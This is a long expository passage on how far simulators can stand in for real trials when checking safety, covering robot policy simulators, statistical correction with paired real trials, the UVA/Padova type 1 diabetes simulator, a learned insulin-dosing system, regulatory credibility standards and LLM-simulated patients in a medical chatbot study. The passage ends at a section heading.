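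The simulated success rates were less accurate than these correlations suggest. Choromanski and colleagues ranked their eight policies accurately, but their simulated success rates were too low. Sato and colleagues reproduced the order of three policies on both tasks, with simulated success mostly 7 to 14 points below real success. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) tested policies from 20 starting positions on each of four tasks, and on three of the tasks their video model tended to give slightly higher scores than the real robot. Since the error can go either way, a developer can't correct for it by always adding or always subtracting a few points.

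Several of these samples are small. Three policies can be ranked in only six ways, so a simulator that guessed at random would be right one time in six. With 15 trials, a difference of 7 to 14 points amounts to one or two trials.

Most of the high correlations come from the people who built the simulator, and the lowest come from the paper that tested simulators built by others. One of those was SIMPLER, whose developers reported a strong correlation in 2024, but with five newer policies its average correlation was 0.40. Jain and colleagues also note that SIMPLER does poorly with recent policies. As described earlier, a simulator's error measured under old policies may not hold for new ones.

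Even the best of the three simulators in *A Practical Recipe*, REALM, had an average rank correlation of only 0.70 with real results. The researchers varied the scenes' appearance, their layout, the wording of the instruction, and the choice of object. For three of these four kinds of change, the policy that did best in REALM also did best in the real trials. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since each policy had at most 45 real trials per kind of change, which gives a standard error of about seven percentage points at a 50% success rate.

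Training the policies briefly on simulated demonstrations raised REALM's rank correlation considerably, to about 0.88. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulator showed less accurately which changes the policies were sensitive to than it did with no extra training. Jain and colleagues used a similar adjustment and also found that too much of it reduced the correlation. A published correlation therefore depends on how the policies were prepared as well as on the simulator.

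Realistic images help, but they may not be essential if the simulated scenes vary enough. For *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) built a fast, rather crude-looking simulator with 915 objects and randomised surfaces. They sent four versions of a policy to an evaluator who didn't know the simulated results. The real and simulated results agreed well across 250 real and 5,000 simulated runs. By contrast, nearly all of Jain and colleagues' policies scored between 90% and 95% on Libero, an older simulated benchmark, though some performed well on real robots and others poorly.

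Many developers do not compare simulated results with real ones. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that most results for agents that control robots by writing code come from simulation, with no paired real trials.

### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

Badithela and colleagues start from the assumption that the simulator is wrong. Their method, SureSim, uses a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. The engineers draw many situations at random, each consisting of, say, an object and a starting position, and run the policy on all of them in the simulator. They also run a random selection of these on the real robot. Call the real score in a situation Y and the simulated score f, both between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, with n pairs and N further simulations, the estimate of real performance is

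average of f over the N simulations + average of (Y − f) over the n pairs

The second term measures the simulator's average error. If the simulator is ten points too optimistic, the difference within pairs will average minus ten points, which cancels the error. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the simulator is bad, though it will be less precise. Statisticians call the general technique prediction-powered inference and have used it to combine a few human labels with many computer predictions, for example in classifying galaxies.

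Badithela and colleagues wanted a confidence interval that would be valid for small samples and for any distribution of scores. They chose a procedure that works like a gambler betting against each possible value of the true average as the results come in, starting with one dollar for each value. If a value is correct, the bets against it are fair, so the gambler has at most a one in ten chance of ever turning that dollar into ten. The 90% interval contains the values for which the gambler has not reached ten dollars.

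The real trials used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The first policy had learnt only to put a tomato on a plate, and the trials tested whether it could handle the other objects. With 60 pairs and 700 further simulations, the average width of the interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. The method reached this precision with over 25% fewer real trials than real testing alone would have needed. For a second policy, a general-purpose model called π0 fine-tuned on seven objects, the reduction was just over 20%.

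Then they left out the hardest starting position, and the benefit disappeared. The real robot now scored 0.98 on average. The correlation between real and simulated scores in the same situation was about −0.05, so the simulator gave no useful indication of where the few problems would occur. The reason is visible in the variance of the correction:

Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2 Cov(Y, f)

Simulation can help only if Var(Y − f), the variance of the difference between real and simulated scores, is smaller than Var(Y), the variance of the real scores alone. For this to hold, the correlation between Y and f must be greater than half the ratio of f's standard deviation to Y's. If the two vary equally, the correlation must exceed 0.5. In the failed case, Var(Y − f) was 0.029 and Var(Y) was 0.014, so adding simulations could only add noise.

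This correlation is different from those in the table, which mostly compare the average scores of several policies. SureSim depends on the simulator predicting which situations a single policy will fail in, and a simulator can rank policies well without doing this. This is a problem for safety because engineers would most like to approve policies that rarely fail, and those few failures are the hardest to predict.

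The guarantee also requires the paired and additional situations to come from the same population. Badithela and colleagues had no simulated collection that matched their toys, so they took more than 2,100 objects from another source and removed those with no real counterpart. In the successful π0 test, the simulated score averaged 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the additional ones. The formula gives about 0.78, but the real trials averaged 0.825. Much of this difference probably comes from the choice of objects. Simulated patients could cause the same problem if they were sicker or healthier than those in a trial.

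### An invented example

Suppose a policy succeeds in 900 of 1,000 simulations. The engineers also run 50 paired trials, with these results:

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 36 | 8 |
| Simulated failure | 1 | 5 |

The 50 pairs include 44 successes in simulation and 37 on the robot. The average difference is −7/50, or −0.14, so the corrected estimate is 0.90 − 0.14 = 0.76, or 76%.

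To find its precision, note that Y − f is −1 in eight pairs, +1 in one pair and 0 in the rest. Its variance is 9/50 − 0.14², or about 0.160. The simulations contribute a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, spread over 1,000 runs. The standard error is

√(0.160/50 + 0.09/1000) ≈ 0.057

With the 50 real trials alone, the estimate would be 74%, with a standard error of √(0.74 × 0.26/50) ≈ 0.062. Without a simulator, the engineers would need about 58 real trials to lower that error to 0.057, so a thousand simulations save them roughly eight real trials, and an unlimited number would save about ten.

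An engineer who looked only at the simulations would report 90%, with a usual 95% interval of about 88% to 92%. The corrected interval runs from about 65% to 87%. The first interval is narrow because it leaves out the simulator's error. Thousands of clean runs proved little in the total variation argument for the same reason.

The correction comes entirely from the real trials. A robot arm can run its 50 real trials in an empty room, where 13 failures leave some objects on the floor. If the algorithm set insulin doses, the failures would be wrong doses given to people, so its developers could not collect the pairs of simulated and real results before the first human trial. They also could not return a patient to the same starting condition for each trial.

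### Robots near people

Trials in an empty room don't reveal what a robot will do when someone is in its way. Choromanski and colleagues looked for dangerous behaviour by editing images of a workspace to include hazards and letting a policy act in the resulting video. Told to grab a red block quickly, the robot touched a human hand beside the block. In another scene, it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The researchers then set up both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. This check was needed because their video model makes errors, such as objects appearing from nowhere. The method works well for finding dangers, but it cannot show that none remain.

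Engineers can also limit what the robot is physically able to do, whatever its policy chooses. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization for robots that share a workspace with people, describes two such methods. One, power and force limiting, keeps any contact below a threshold for each part of the body. If the robot presses a person against something, for instance, the limit is 140 newtons for the hand and 65 for the face. Setting the accompanying pressure limits required tests on people, even though the limits do not depend on the policy. They are based on a University of Mainz study in which researchers measured the pressure at which pain began at 29 places on the bodies of 100 volunteers.

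The other method, speed and separation monitoring, stops the robot before a person can reach it. The minimum distance is roughly

distance the person can walk before the robot stops + distance the robot travels before it stops + a margin for sensor error

Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.3 seconds. At the specification's assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the person covers 0.64 metres in those 0.4 seconds. The robot covers 0.10 metres before braking and 0.15 while braking. It must therefore start reacting when the person is 0.89 metres away, plus the margin. The calculation depends on the robot's brakes and sensors, not its policy, so it holds while the policy is still learning, as long as the learning program cannot change the safety system. Health trials can limit an algorithm's actions in a similar way.

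These limits deal with collisions. They would reduce harm if the robot touched the hand beside the red block, but would not stop it from closing the laptop on the scissors, which takes little force or speed.

A car on a public road cannot work within such limits, because it has to travel fast enough to kill someone. Developers have instead put a safety driver behind the wheel to take over when the software makes a mistake. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Long stretches without a mistake make it hard for anyone to stay alert, so this safeguard can weaken as the software improves.

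### How many miles would prove a car safe

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety without a simulator. Human drivers in the United States were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing that driverless cars were no worse than human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

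Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet far longer, about 8.8 billion miles or 400 years. The relative margin of error on a count of k deaths is about 1.96/√k, so a 20% margin requires about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the public began using the cars, and that developers would need other methods, including simulation.

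Fleets have since grown well beyond 100 cars. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reported 127 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat through September 2025, a little under half of the 275 million. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so their rate can be measured over fewer miles. Over those 127 million miles, Waymo reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than it would expect from human drivers in the same areas. This is strong evidence about the cars' record, but Waymo collected it by driving among the public, after years of tests with safety drivers. The software also changed during that time, so combining all the miles assumes that no update made the cars appreciably more dangerous.

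## Simulated patients and the artificial pancreas

In January 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal tests of programs that control insulin pumps. Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova had built it. This is probably the clearest case of a regulator accepting simulated patients as grounds for a trial on real ones. It is also well documented that the simulator underestimated the risk of low blood sugar. Patients in the trials that followed had far more episodes than the simulated patients.

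People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it for life. Their usual target is 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre (3.9 to 10 millimoles per litre). Years above that range damage the eyes, kidneys and blood vessels. Levels below it are dangerous much sooner, because the brain depends on glucose and stores only a few minutes' supply. An artificial pancreas, or closed-loop system, consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that uses the sensor's readings to set the dose. Insulin delivered under the skin acts slowly, and the pump can't remove it afterwards, so the algorithm has to base each dose on a forecast of glucose levels.

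### How the researchers made 300 patients

*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2009) describes a simulator with three parts: 300 simulated patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children), a model of the errors of three commercial glucose sensors, and a model of how two commercial pumps deliver insulin. The sensor errors matter because the algorithm never receives the true glucose level, and an algorithm that does well with perfect readings may respond badly to a faulty reading.

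Each simulated patient follows the same equations, which Visentin (2016) sets out in full in *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*. The two core equations track two stores of glucose. Gp is the glucose in the blood and in tissues that exchange glucose with it quickly, and Gt is the glucose in tissues that exchange it more slowly, such as muscle and fat.

change in Gp per minute = release by liver and kidneys + glucose from the meal − use by brain and red blood cells − loss in urine − k₁Gp + k₂Gt

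change in Gt per minute = k₁Gp − k₂Gt − use that depends on insulin

The constants k₁ and k₂ set how fast glucose moves between the two stores. Further equations describe how insulin moves from the pump through the skin into the blood, where, after another delay, it reduces the liver's release of glucose and increases glucose use in muscle and fat. The model has 26 free parameters, and a virtual patient is essentially a list of values for them.

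To find realistic values, the researchers used a study of 204 people who ate a meal containing a chemical tracer while receiving two more tracers by infusion. The tracers let them estimate separately how fast glucose entered the blood from the gut, how fast the liver released it and how fast the tissues used it. Blood glucose measurements alone could not separate these rates, because rapid absorption with rapid use can produce the same curve as slow absorption with slow use. Robot engineers face the same problem when errors in a block's mass and friction cancel.

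The researchers fitted the model to each of the 204 people, then calculated each parameter's average and how the parameters varied together. They drew virtual patients at random from that joint distribution. Drawing each parameter separately would have produced combinations that no real body has.

None of the 204 people had diabetes. At the time, tracer data on this scale existed only for people without it. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) explains how the researchers adapted the numbers for type 1 diabetes. They replaced the body's own insulin with insulin from a pump, raised the liver's average glucose release, and assumed that people with diabetes vary as much as people without it. They also assumed that children respond more strongly to insulin than adults do, and adolescents less strongly.

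### What the FDA accepted

The acceptance covered preclinical tests of certain insulin treatments, including closed-loop algorithms. To request a human trial, a developer could present simulated results where the FDA would previously have expected results from animals. Simulation did not replace any human trials. Patek, Bequette and colleagues (2009) set out a test procedure meant to support these requests in a separate paper with the same main title, *In silico preclinical trials*.

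It was also narrower than later descriptions suggest. According to Dalla Man and colleagues, it applied to a single meal. Users could simulate several meals in a row, but the results would be unrealistic because a virtual patient responded to insulin exactly the same way at breakfast and at dinner. The simulation also left out exercise.

Within those limits, the simulator was convenient. According to *Diabetes Technology*, simulating a day of closed-loop control takes under two seconds for one patient, so all 300 patients would take less than ten minutes. It also warns that good simulated performance does not guarantee good performance in people, and recommends simulation for trying extreme situations and ruling out poor designs. A rough simulator is good enough for these uses. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists situations that researchers could not ethically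 or practically arrange with patients, such as lost sensor data, large calibration errors and meals that the user forgets to announce.

By 2014, 32 academic research groups had used the simulator. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* reports that, as of 2018, nobody had run an animal experiment to design an artificial-pancreas algorithm since the simulator's acceptance. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the simulator's developers that six closed-loop algorithms had since reached clinical practice, two of them cleared in both the United States and Europe.

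### Half of the low episodes were missing

In *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014), the simulator's developers acknowledged its main error, which was that simulated patients had low blood sugar much less often than patients in recent closed-loop trials. They then compared both the original simulator and a revised version with data from 24 adults.

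Each adult had spent two sessions of 22 hours in hospital, one on their usual pump treatment and one with an algorithm in control, and had eaten dinner and breakfast each time. This gave 96 records of glucose after a meal. For each record, the researchers gave the same meal and the same insulin to all 100 virtual adults and chose the one whose glucose followed the real curve most closely. They scored the match by

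FIT = 1 − √[ Σ(measured − simulated)² / Σ(measured − average measured)² ]

A simulated curve scores 1 if it is a perfect match and 0 if it is no better than a flat line at the person's average. Visentin gives the results in detail.

| | Real patients | 2008 simulator | 2013 simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average glucose (mg/dL) | 156.9 | 155.9 | 157.3 |
| Episodes of low glucose (below 70) | 37 | 19 | 32 |
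| Time with low glucose | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Episodes of high glucose (above 180) | 72 | 61 | 67 |

The 2008 version matched average glucose to within 1 mg/dL but missed about half of the low episodes, so checking only the average would have hidden the problem. A separate analysis rated how much each simulated value would mislead a doctor. In the normal and high ranges, over 99% of the 2008 version's values were accurate or harmlessly wrong, but only 41% were in the low range. The revised version raised the low-range figure to 86%.

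This method favours the simulator, because it picks the best of 100 virtual patients after the real result is known. That makes the failure of the 2008 version more convincing and the success of the 2013 version less so. If even the best match often stayed out of the low range when the real person did not, the fault was probably in the equations, not in the choice of patients. A good match shows only that a suitable virtual patient exists, not that such patients are as common in the simulator as in the population, as Visentin acknowledges. A single virtual patient also could not match both dinner and breakfast for the same person.

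### The revisions of 2013 and 2017

The 2013 version changed what happens when glucose falls. Experiments had shown that insulin then becomes more effective, contrary to what one might expect, so a dose that is slightly too large does more harm than the original equations implied. Dalla Man and colleagues added a term for this:

use that depends on insulin = [Vm0 + Vmx · X · (1 + r₁ · risk)] · Gt / (Km0 + Gt)

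X is the delayed action of insulin, and Vm0, Vmx, Km0 and r₁ are patient parameters. The risk term is zero while glucose is at or above the patient's resting level, grows as glucose falls below that level, and stays constant below 60 mg/dL. Without the risk term, the equation is the same as the 2008 version.

The researchers also added glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release glucose when blood glucose drops. This response weakens over years of diabetes, so they specified how long each virtual patient had had the disease. Other changes lowered the average resting glucose from 140 to 120 mg/dL and removed virtual patients with implausible bodies.

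Stronger insulin lowers glucose further and glucagon raises it again, so how often glucose falls too low depends on the balance between two new and uncertain parts of the model. The researchers tested the insulin part against data from 32 people with diabetes whose glucose they had deliberately lowered to 50 mg/dL. The model, which had no glucagon in this test, fitted the data down to 60 mg/dL but below that predicted lower values than the patients had. The researchers had expected this and attributed the difference to the body's defences. That explanation is reasonable, but any error in the new insulin term would also be part of the difference.

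The revised simulator somewhat overestimated how often patients have low glucose. Its virtual patients spent 6.2% of the time with low glucose, against 4.0% for the real ones, a statistically significant difference. In a safety test, overestimating this risk is better than underestimating it, but developers who trust the simulator may make their algorithms too cautious and leave patients with high glucose.

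Later data came from people with diabetes. Visentin fitted the model to 141 records from 47 patients, each studied for three 23-hour sessions, and got a satisfactory fit only after letting the response to insulin differ between breakfast and later meals. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* (Resalat, El Youssef and colleagues, 2019) reports that these patients' response to insulin was about 30% weaker than the simulator's standard values. Nobody had measured this large error in one of the model's most important quantities until eight years after the FDA's decision.

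A tracer study of 20 patients then provided seven patterns of how the response varies between breakfast, lunch and dinner. On average it was weakest at breakfast, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers assigned each virtual patient one of these patterns. *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal* (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting version, usually dated 2017, as valid for a single day. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still lists rigid modelling of exercise and limited handling of fat and protein among the simulator's weaknesses.

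This change matters most for adaptive algorithms. If a virtual patient's body never changes, an algorithm can find good doses once and has no further need to adapt. Using a simulator with variation through the day, Visentin compared an adaptive algorithm with a fixed one over a simulated month, and the adaptive one controlled glucose better. But the developers later described the simulator as valid for only a single day. The test also did not include illness, weight change or new habits, which are good reasons to want an adaptive algorithm.

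Resalat and colleagues built a rival set of virtual patients and tested it in a way closer to what developers need. They ran the same algorithm on 20 real patients and on 20 virtual ones matched by weight and daily insulin, with the same meals, for three and a half days. The algorithm responded to each virtual patient's simulated glucose, so an error in that glucose would also affect the next dose. In the comparison with 24 adults, the virtual patients had instead received the same insulin as the real ones, so the algorithm never responded to the simulated glucose. Resalat's virtual patients spent 78% of the time in the target range and 3.4% below it, compared with 74% and 2.8% for the real patients. Neither difference was statistically significant, though with 20 patients a moderate error could easily go undetected.

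### Why the early trials were still defensible

The 2008 simulator underestimated how often blood glucose fell too low, which was the harm a first trial most needed to avoid. Worse, developers had tuned their algorithms in it. An algorithm that gives slightly too much insulin looks better in a simulator that lacks half of the lows, so the tuning could have favoured dangerous designs.

The trials also relied on monitoring patients in hospital. In the study of 24 adults, staff took blood every 30 minutes after meals, and every 15 minutes if a low had begun or seemed close. They knew in advance to watch for low blood sugar, which doctors have treated for a century. A conscious patient usually recovers within minutes of taking some sugar. The simulator's error therefore led to more treated lows than expected, but not to more irreversible injuries.

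Patients' usual treatment was not safe either. *Multinational study of subcutaneous model-predictive closed-loop control in type 1 diabetes mellitus* (Cobelli, Maran and colleagues, 2010) reports the first multinational trial, which began in the year of the FDA's decision. Patients had 23 episodes of low glucose at night on their usual treatment and five with the algorithm in control. They also spent 78% of the night in a narrow target range with the algorithm, compared with 64% on their usual treatment. The simulator had underestimated how often lows occur, but the algorithms developed with it still did better than the usual treatment.

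This defence applies to little beyond supervised trials. A severe low can cause a seizure or unconsciousness, and someone asleep alone at home may not wake up to treat it. If the FDA had let developers go straight from the same simulations to home use, the missing lows would have been a serious problem. The defence also depends on harm appearing quickly. If an algorithm's mistakes took months to harm a patient, staff could take measurements all night without detecting a problem.

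The hospital trials also supplied pairs of real and simulated results under the same meals and doses. Robot engineers can collect such pairs in an empty room, but here they came from the first patients, and the developers used them to revise the simulator for later patients.

### A learned insulin policy reaches patients

Engineers wrote the early artificial-pancreas algorithms largely around explicit models of glucose. More recent algorithms learn their policy, often in a copy of the same simulator. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, published in January 2026, describes a test on 20 virtual patients in Simglucose, a free program based on the Virginia/Padova simulator. The paper cites the FDA's approval as evidence of reliability. But Simglucose has only 30 virtual patients and reproduces the 2008 version, which produced half as many lows as real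 patients had. Reinforcement learning favors whatever raises its score, so a danger missing from the simulator is a more serious flaw here than it was for the earlier algorithms.

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, a system for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. RL-DITR advises doctors on injected insulin doses rather than controlling a pump. It was trained on the records of 12,981 patients at hospitals in Shanghai, covering nearly 120,000 days of treatment.

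The system has two parts, a patient model and a policy. The patient model is a neural network rather than a set of equations about the body, and it learned from the records to predict a patient's glucose at seven points in the day. The policy then learned by proposing doses to the patient model and receiving a reward when the predicted glucose was good. Wang and colleagues also trained the policy to imitate the doctors' doses, which kept it from straying far from normal practice.

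The patient model was only moderately accurate. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.7 with real glucose and were off by 2.1 mmol/L on average, or 2.3 on records held back for external testing. The target range is only 6.1 mmol/L wide, so an average error could make glucose that is about to fall dangerously low look well within range. Imitating doctors was an important safeguard because the simulator was so rough.

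Wang and colleagues then found that patients whose real doses were close to the system's suggestions tended to have better glucose levels. This is weak evidence that the suggestions were better, because patients whose diabetes is easy to control probably receive ordinary doses, which the system had learned to suggest, and also do well.

The researchers next compared the system's doses for 40 past patients, and those of 15 doctors, with doses agreed by an expert panel. The system's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors. Experts who did not know who had written each plan also rated the system's plans above those of the junior and intermediate doctors and slightly below those of the senior doctors. In a second group of 45 patients, a panel of three preferred the system's plan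 to the treating doctor's in 64% of comparisons, and in 66% when they repeated the review at least two weeks later.

Blinding kept the experts from favoring or penalizing a plan because it came from a machine. But they judged the plans only on paper, and a plan that looks sensible may still lead to poor glucose control. The researchers then tried the system with 20 patients, whose doctors assessed its advice at the bedside. In the second round of review, the doctors adopted 77.5% of its plans.

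The last step was a trial in 16 hospital patients over five days, with no comparison group. Doctors reviewed the system's recommendations and adopted 90.2% of them. Between the first and last 24 hours, average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L and time in the target range rose from 61% to 86%. Time below the range barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%, and no patient had low glucose severe enough to need clinical intervention.

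### What 16 patients can show

A trial of this size can show whether the system works in a hospital's routine. The data arrived, the doctors could use the advice and mostly agreed with it, and no major fault appeared. If the system had caused severely low blood sugar in, say, a third of patients, the researchers would almost certainly have seen at least one case.

The trial cannot show that the system caused the improvement. The patients had entered hospital to get their glucose under control, with regulated meals and specialists adjusting their insulin. Most would probably have improved over five days anyway. A comparison group treated by the same doctors without the system would have shown how much improvement came from hospital care alone.

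The evidence on rare harm is weaker still. None of the 16 patients had a severe low, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 17% on the rate in similar patients over five days, by the same formula used for clean simulated runs. If the true rate were 1%, there would be an 85% chance of no severe lows in a trial of 16 patients. A trial would need about 300 patients for a 95% chance of at least one.

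Even that bound applies to the system together with its doctors, who did not adopt about one recommendation in ten. A few of those might have been dangerous, so a pump that carried out every recommendation automatically would need its own trial. Wang and colleagues also evaluated the same version of the model at every stage, so the sequence of tests supports only that version, not one that continued to learn from patients.

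Balmus and colleagues describe a later, larger randomised trial of 72 people with type 1 diabetes, in which dosing did adapt. Researchers fitted a model to each person's records of glucose, insulin and meals, then reran those records with different pump settings, a method called replay simulation. They used the results to improve the settings every two weeks. Participants with access to their simulated counterpart could also try out changes. They spent more time in the target range, and a blood measure of long-term glucose improved. The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than RL-DITR has, though only the settings of an existing dosing algorithm adapted.

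### How regulators judge a simulation

An in silico trial tests a treatment on a group of virtual patients. These trials have spread well beyond diabetes. Passini and colleagues (2017), for example, tested 62 compounds on 1,213 simulated human heart cells. According to Balmus and colleagues, the simulations identified which compounds could cause a dangerous heart rhythm with 89% accuracy, compared with 75% for experiments on rabbit hearts. Few simulators have been compared so directly with the animal test they might replace.

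In 2008 regulators had no general method for deciding when to believe a simulation. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published one in 2018 as V&V 40, a standard for models of medical devices. Under V&V 40, a model is credible only for a stated purpose, called the context of use. The developer first states the question and how the model will help answer it. The developer then assesses model influence, which is how much the decision rests on the model rather than on other evidence, and the consequence of error, which is how much harm a wrong decision could do. Together these determine the model risk, and a model with higher risk needs more testing.

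For the Virginia/Padova simulator, the same equations would carry very different risks in different uses:

| Use | Model influence | Consequence of error |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting poor algorithms before any trial | High | Low: developers lose time or discard a good design |
| Starting a supervised hospital trial | Moderate: the model replaces animal tests, but staff and blood tests protect patients | Moderate: usually a low that staff treat at once |
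| Sending an algorithm home with no hospital trial | Very high | Severe: possibly a seizure or death during sleep |

The 2008 version was good enough for the first row and, with hindsight, just barely for the second. Its validation would not have supported the third. The method also explains why citing the FDA's acceptance is not enough to support a learned policy run in a free copy of the simulator, since both the program and the purpose have changed.

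Regulators have since adopted the approach widely. In 2022 a US law, the FDA Modernization Act 2.0, removed the requirement to test new drugs on animals before trials on people and allowed computer models among the alternatives. FDA guidance from 2023 extended V&V 40 and lists eight kinds of evidence for a model's credibility. One is a comparison of results from virtual and real populations, like the one the developers made with the 24 adults. In January 2026 an international body of drug regulators and companies adopted ICH M15, the first common guideline on the use of models in drug development. The guideline adds a criterion called model impact, which is how far the use of the model departs from what regulators normally expect. By this definition, replacing a clinical trial with virtual patients has a high impact.

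Practice lags behind the guidelines. For each of five organ systems, Balmus and colleagues chose the example that best fitted ICH M15, and only one of the five had a defined context of use. Their diabetes example, a 2023 comparison of fast-acting insulins, used the Virginia/Padova simulator without independent validation data. The simulated insulin levels matched experiments, but the researchers had used those same experiments to set up the model.

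The FDA's guidance also gives no specific advice on how to generate virtual patients, and there is no guidance yet on managing a model that updates continuously. A simulator refitted to each patient every two weeks, as in the trial of 72 people, is a slightly different model after each refit, and the evidence for its credibility comes from earlier versions.

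## Simulated users and the testing of chatbots

A simulator for an insulin pump has to predict a patient's glucose. To test a chatbot the same way, developers have to predict what a person will type and what they will do with the answer. Nobody has equations for that, so developers usually have a second language model, called a user simulator, play the person.

### How a language model plays the user

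The developer gives the simulator a written role, which covers who the user is, what they want and sometimes how they write. The chatbot under test receives none of this. The simulator writes an opening message, the chatbot replies, and a program passes messages between them until the task is finished or the conversation reaches a set length. A fixed rule or a third model then scores the result. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, write the simulated user's next message as a random draw from

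π_u( · | I, S, H )

where I is what the user knows and wants, S is their style of writing, and H is the conversation so far. The chatbot sees H but not I or S. Without this difference in information it could complete the task without talking to the user at all.

Developers use simulators mainly because testing with people is slow and expensive. Dou and colleagues paid about $10,000 to collect 909 conversations, each of which took a person more than 20 minutes. Their simulators cost less than 3% as much as the human evaluation. A simulator can also repeat a test under the same conditions, without exposing anyone to a half-trained chatbot. Some developers also train chatbots on simulated conversations, which requires far more conversations than a study with volunteers could supply.

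The obvious worry is that companies train language models to be helpful assistants, and a helpful assistant may not make a realistic patient.

### A medical chatbot with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student develops a terrible headache at the cinema. They revised each scenario until they agreed which of five options, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance, the patient should choose. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the medical conditions that might explain the symptoms.

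The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios as if they were the patient, then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group supplied 600 responses.

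When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the three models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better at choosing the right action than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

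Information was lost both during the conversations and afterward. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. So about 26 percentage points were lost before the right condition came up, and at least another 34 were lost between the conversation and the participant's answer.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. One person whose scenario described gallstones did not mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully reply.

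The models made mistakes too. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. One recommended a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. In another pair of transcripts, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in similar words, but GPT-4o sent one to emergency care and advised the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important clue that a doctor would have asked about.

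Participants had trouble recognising the right condition even when it came up. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. The scoring somewhat exaggerates the drop from the models' suggestions to participants' answers, because it counted an answer as correct if any condition in it matched, which favours longer lists. However, the same rule applied to the control group.

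### The simulated patients did much better

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with simulated patients. They gave GPT-4o the same scenarios and instructed it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and not invent symptoms. It held ten conversations for each combination of model and scenario, 300 in all.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
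|---|---|---|
| Models given the scenario directly | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The simulation reproduced part of the drop in naming conditions, but it made the chatbots look nearly twice as effective as they were. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one, so ten conversations gave little more information than one would have.

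The simulation was also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. Bean and colleagues fitted a line to the results for each model. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored ten points higher on a scenario, people did too. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing an action and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model, so a moderate relationship is possible. Scores on medical licensing exam questions were no better at predicting people's results. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on exam questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

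The participants were themselves pretending to be ill. A real patient can feel where the pain is instead of reading about it, but may be too frightened to describe it well. It is hard to know which effect would be larger.

### Would current models do better?

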